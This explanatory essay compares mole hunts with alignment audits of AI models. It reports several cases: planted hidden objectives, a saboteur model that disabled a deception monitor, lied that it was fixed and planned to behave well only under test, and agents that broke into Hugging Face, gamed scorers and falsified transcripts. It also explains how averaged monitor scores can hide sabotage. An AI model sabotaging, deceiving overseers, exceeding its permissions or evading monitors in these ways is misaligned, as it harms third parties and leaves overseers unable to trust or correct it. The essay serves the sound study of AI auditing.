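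Asking more questions of the same kind would not help much. If a model gives 800 good answers to eight ordinary questions asked 100 times each, we can be fairly confident that it answers those questions badly less than 0.4 percent of the time. But suppose it misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain cue, that one prompt in 10,000 contains it, and that a fifth of the answers to those prompts are bad. Even a tester who used 800 different prompts drawn from everyday use would have less than a 2 percent chance of seeing a bad answer. If the same model answered ten million prompts a day, about 200 of its answers would be bad.

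Nobody knows the real figures, partly because researchers deliberately gave most of the models in these studies their faults. Unlike researchers who study captured spies, they know every model that has the fault, so they can count how often a test misses it. But a fault planted with a few thousand examples at the end of training may behave differently from one that develops throughout training. The reward-hacking study is more realistic because the model learned to cheat through trial and error, though the researchers had told it how to cheat and had chosen tasks where cheating was rewarded.

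Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, but they point out that any bad examples that slip into commercial training will be mixed with a great many harmless ones. In their experiments, such mixing removed almost all the bad answers to ordinary questions but left many of those that depended on a cue.

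## What auditors of AI models can inspect, and what they have found

An auditor who only asks a model ordinary questions can miss a fault that needs a cue to trigger it. But the people who hunted Ames and Hanssen had checks besides interviews, and most of these have a counterpart in an alignment audit, which investigates whether an AI model has aims or habits its developer did not intend.

### Counterparts to interviews, logs and bank statements

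| Check on a person | Check on a model | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Questioning the model | Odd answers, contradictions, admissions | An aim the model has learned not to admit |
| Access log | Record of its actions | What it opened, changed or sent | Actions outside the record, or false entries |
| Bank statements | Training data and rewards | What its developer taught and rewarded | An aim that no single example explains |
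| Private notes | Written reasoning | Plans the model spells out | Plans it does not write down |
| None | Internal activity | Ideas it is using but not mentioning | Anything the auditor can't interpret |

An auditor can question a model in ways that would not have worked on Ames or any other person. She can ask the same thing a thousand times, have the model write the user's side of the conversation, or write the first words of the model's answer, such as "I should remember not to mention", and let it continue.

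Training data are the closest equivalent to bank statements because they show what the model was rewarded for, and the model usually can't alter them afterwards. They are harder to interpret than a deposit with a date and an amount, because a model may pick up an aim from thousands of examples that never mention it. The developer holds the data, so an outside auditor has to ask for them.

Researchers often inspect a model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activity into "features". Each feature tends to be active when the model is dealing with a particular idea. If a feature for cheating is active while the model writes a recipe, that is a clue that the model may be cheating. The auditor can then switch the feature off and see whether the recipe changes.

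### Four teams and a model that put chocolate in sushi

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on a model that had deliberately been given a hidden aim. Developers train chatbots partly by having a second model, the reward model, score their answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

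Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated. After a period of open exploration, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain it and list other behaviours with the same cause. The model put chocolate in sushi and wrote that the chocolate added depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the start of a private note for the model to continue, the continuation sometimes showed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

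Three of the four teams found the answer, each by locating the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes by searching the model's features. Marks and colleagues later found the same documents just as easily without them, by searching the training data for text about unintended AI behaviour. The features were more useful on a harder problem. When the researchers started from a recipe the model had written for a chocolate omelette, a text search found only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they had caused the model to include chocolate.

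This is good evidence for auditing records, but the experiment favoured that method because the training data included documents that explained the model's fault, which a real model's training data may not. The errors also surfaced unusually often, appearing in 2.4 percent of the model's outputs when it was given an empty prompt. The researchers attribute this to how they trained the model. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams.

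### Fifty-six models with planted habits

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator to repeat the test many times. They planted 14 habits, ranging from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They taught each habit through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It finished each examination with ten guesses about the habit, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right.

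| What the investigator could use | Share of runs in which it found the habit |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that had the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that had it write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that wrote the start of its answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
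| Conversation, plus a tool that pushed its internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another AI model to write a wide range of prompts. Without that second model, the same techniques did no better than conversation. Tools that worked on internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on some of the easier models, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confessing. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these, much as the CIA did on false leads from defectors.

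One planted habit, giving only positive feedback, appeared only when the user was an Anthropic researcher. The investigator rarely discovered this by conversing with the model. When it had the model write users' messages instead, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the habit in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A model's output can therefore sometimes reveal a cue that its auditor might not have guessed.

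How a model was trained into its habit affected the investigator's success as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the habit from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which group a model with a real hidden objective would resemble.

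The scoring was also lenient, since an investigator allowed ten guesses will often include the right one. And because all 56 models had a planted habit, the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. An auditor needs that figure too, just as a mole hunter who treats drinking as a warning sign needs to know how many loyal officers drink.

### Three saboteurs that did not hide

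Anthropic uses its existing models to help build and check new ones, so a disloyal model could damage its successors. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether the company's usual pre-release audit would catch such a model. They trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An automated program put the models through staged situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

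He sorted all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97 percent, and put the chance for both harmless models below 50 percent. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashed program that watched other models for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of signs and reported that the program was fixed.

The automated program caught only one of the three saboteurs without Bowman's help. Its notes on single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the sabotage did not stand out in the overall report or the average scores. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 9 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.07, close to the 2 that a model with no bad transcripts would get. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

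Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit. They resembled Michael Allen, the clerk who boasted of his foreign contacts, far more than Ana Montes. The test therefore suggests that Anthropic would notice a model that sabotaged it openly, but gives little evidence about whether it would notice a careful one. Two harmless models are also too few to measure the rate of false alarms. An auditor who wrongly accused 30 percent of innocent models would still clear both about half the time.

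### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In all these tests, researchers had planted the fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are models working with software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had planned the break-in, which happened while the agents were taking a test of hacking ability in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment.

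There had been earlier signs. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service in May, and around 26 May a team at the company saw some of the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, they found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the notes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

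The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed first, through its own monitoring, which uses an AI model to sort security alerts. It analysed more than 17,000 logged events and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but it didn't know which model they used. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

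On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity in their own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The culprit could be identified only by combining the two companies' records, much as investigators had combined Ames's bank statements with the FBI's notes on his lunches. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July and named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

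Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research then studied the agents' messages and transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and aimed to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed.

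The training records helped to explain where the behaviour came from. OpenAI found in them that cheating had become more common during training and had sometimes earned a reward. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, obtained the original, copied it and received a good score. OpenAI had these records before the intrusion, but it says that hindsight made it better at finding such behaviour in them.

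| Stage | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | Monitoring at OpenAI flagged the agents' earlier activity, and monitoring at Hugging Face flagged the break-in | Records of activity |
| Singling out | Credentials and an outside account appeared in both companies' investigations | Third-party confirmation |
| Proof | Messages and transcripts showed the agents planning and carrying out the attack | The agents' own writings and actions |
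| Ending | The main coordinating agents stopped on 12 July, probably because of an unrelated process; Hugging Face locked out the rest, and OpenAI later stopped the tests | Partly luck, then containment |

The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting people, and no agent did so. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent recognised malicious activity and took no part in it, but kept quiet, as did the colleagues who walked in on Jeffrey Carney. Developers could give agents an obvious way to report, though the agents might not use it.

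The intrusion does not prove that the agents led a double life. It lasted only days, and they wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. They knew they were exceeding their instructions, but their known motives were to pass the test and help each other, and nobody has shown that they had a lasting hidden aim. They tried to fool the automated scorer and security checks, but only rarely seemed to think about deceiving people. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The outside investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, so they can't rule one out.

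### Recognising a test and writing down the plan

The agents knew that they were taking a test. Auditors worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because the model may behave well until the test is over. If a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks, an auditor should see about 50 bad results in 1,000 tests that the model can't tell from real work. But if the model recognises 99 percent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only ten remain in which it might misbehave, and the auditor has about a 40 percent chance of seeing even one bad result.

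One of Anthropic's saboteurs reasoned in this way when, in a staged scene, an employee claimed emergency powers and ordered it to release another model without permission. The saboteur wrote that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic" and questioned whether the situation was real. It reasoned that if this was a test, refusing might earn trust that would give it more freedom for sabotage later, and it refused. Its written reasoning revealed the hidden goal, but anyone who saw only the refusal would have praised the model. Treutlein and colleagues did not train any saboteur to recognise tests, and they suggest that future work try this.

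At OpenAI, awareness of the test instead led the agents to work on falsifying their transcripts. They had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had got their answers, but OpenAI did not use a scorer of that kind. A model that recognises a test may therefore fake the evidence rather than behave better.

At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, about 7 percent, contained false results for commands that agents had run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors ultimately receive. Both statements may be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. The investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications than the small, obvious tests they found. A record that the model can alter is as unreliable as the account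 statements Madoff printed for his clients.

The agents apparently did not try to falsify their written reasoning, and OpenAI describes them as highly explicit in it about their attempts to deceive. This makes the reasoning valuable to auditors as long as models write it openly and people can follow it. Developers might accidentally make it less useful by penalising a model for writing down its plans to cheat. The model might then learn to leave them out, just as the model that put chocolate in sushi learned not to admit its aim.

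The reasoning was already hard to read in places. Agents often wrote in clipped phrases, such as "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That example is clear, but the investigators found many others difficult to interpret without a lot of context. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so nobody could read them all. The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed them. Kim Philby, a Soviet spy inside British intelligence, would have been in a similar position when he helped his service interpret evidence of Soviet spying.

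### Who supplies the records and pays the auditor

Anthropic's researchers trained the models and ran the audits in two of the three experiments, and took part in the third. This arrangement is reasonable for testing methods, and in the 2025 game the company kept the training and investigation teams strictly apart. But audits involving the developer's own researchers are a weaker basis for assuring the public that a model is safe. In Gujarat, auditors reported more pollution once the factories no longer chose and paid them, and an AI developer that picks its own auditor has a similar influence over the audit.

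The investigators from METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis, which they valued at roughly $400,000. Refusing a fee removes one reason to please the company, but unpaid investigators still need its permission to get access and may hope to be invited back after future incidents. OpenAI also retained the security firm CrowdStrike, among other experts, to assist its lawyers.

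OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, supplied the records and could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators agreed beforehand that they could describe these terms, and they state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected. They pointed out gaps, returned twice and received a larger set chosen by a simple search.

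They then checked the larger set for completeness by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The SEC's examiners never checked Madoff's records this way. The test is sensible, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts. Hugging Face's log, which would have been a record from outside OpenAI, was not one of the two main sources.

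The agreed questions also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's repairs would work. According to The Decoder, METR had already called for independent investigations covering both. It had also acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas the outside researchers had six days at OpenAI.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could ask for logs on the day of an alert, instead of negotiating for them after an attack. They would still depend on the company if its staff chose which logs to give them, or if it could dismiss them for reporting unwelcome findings.
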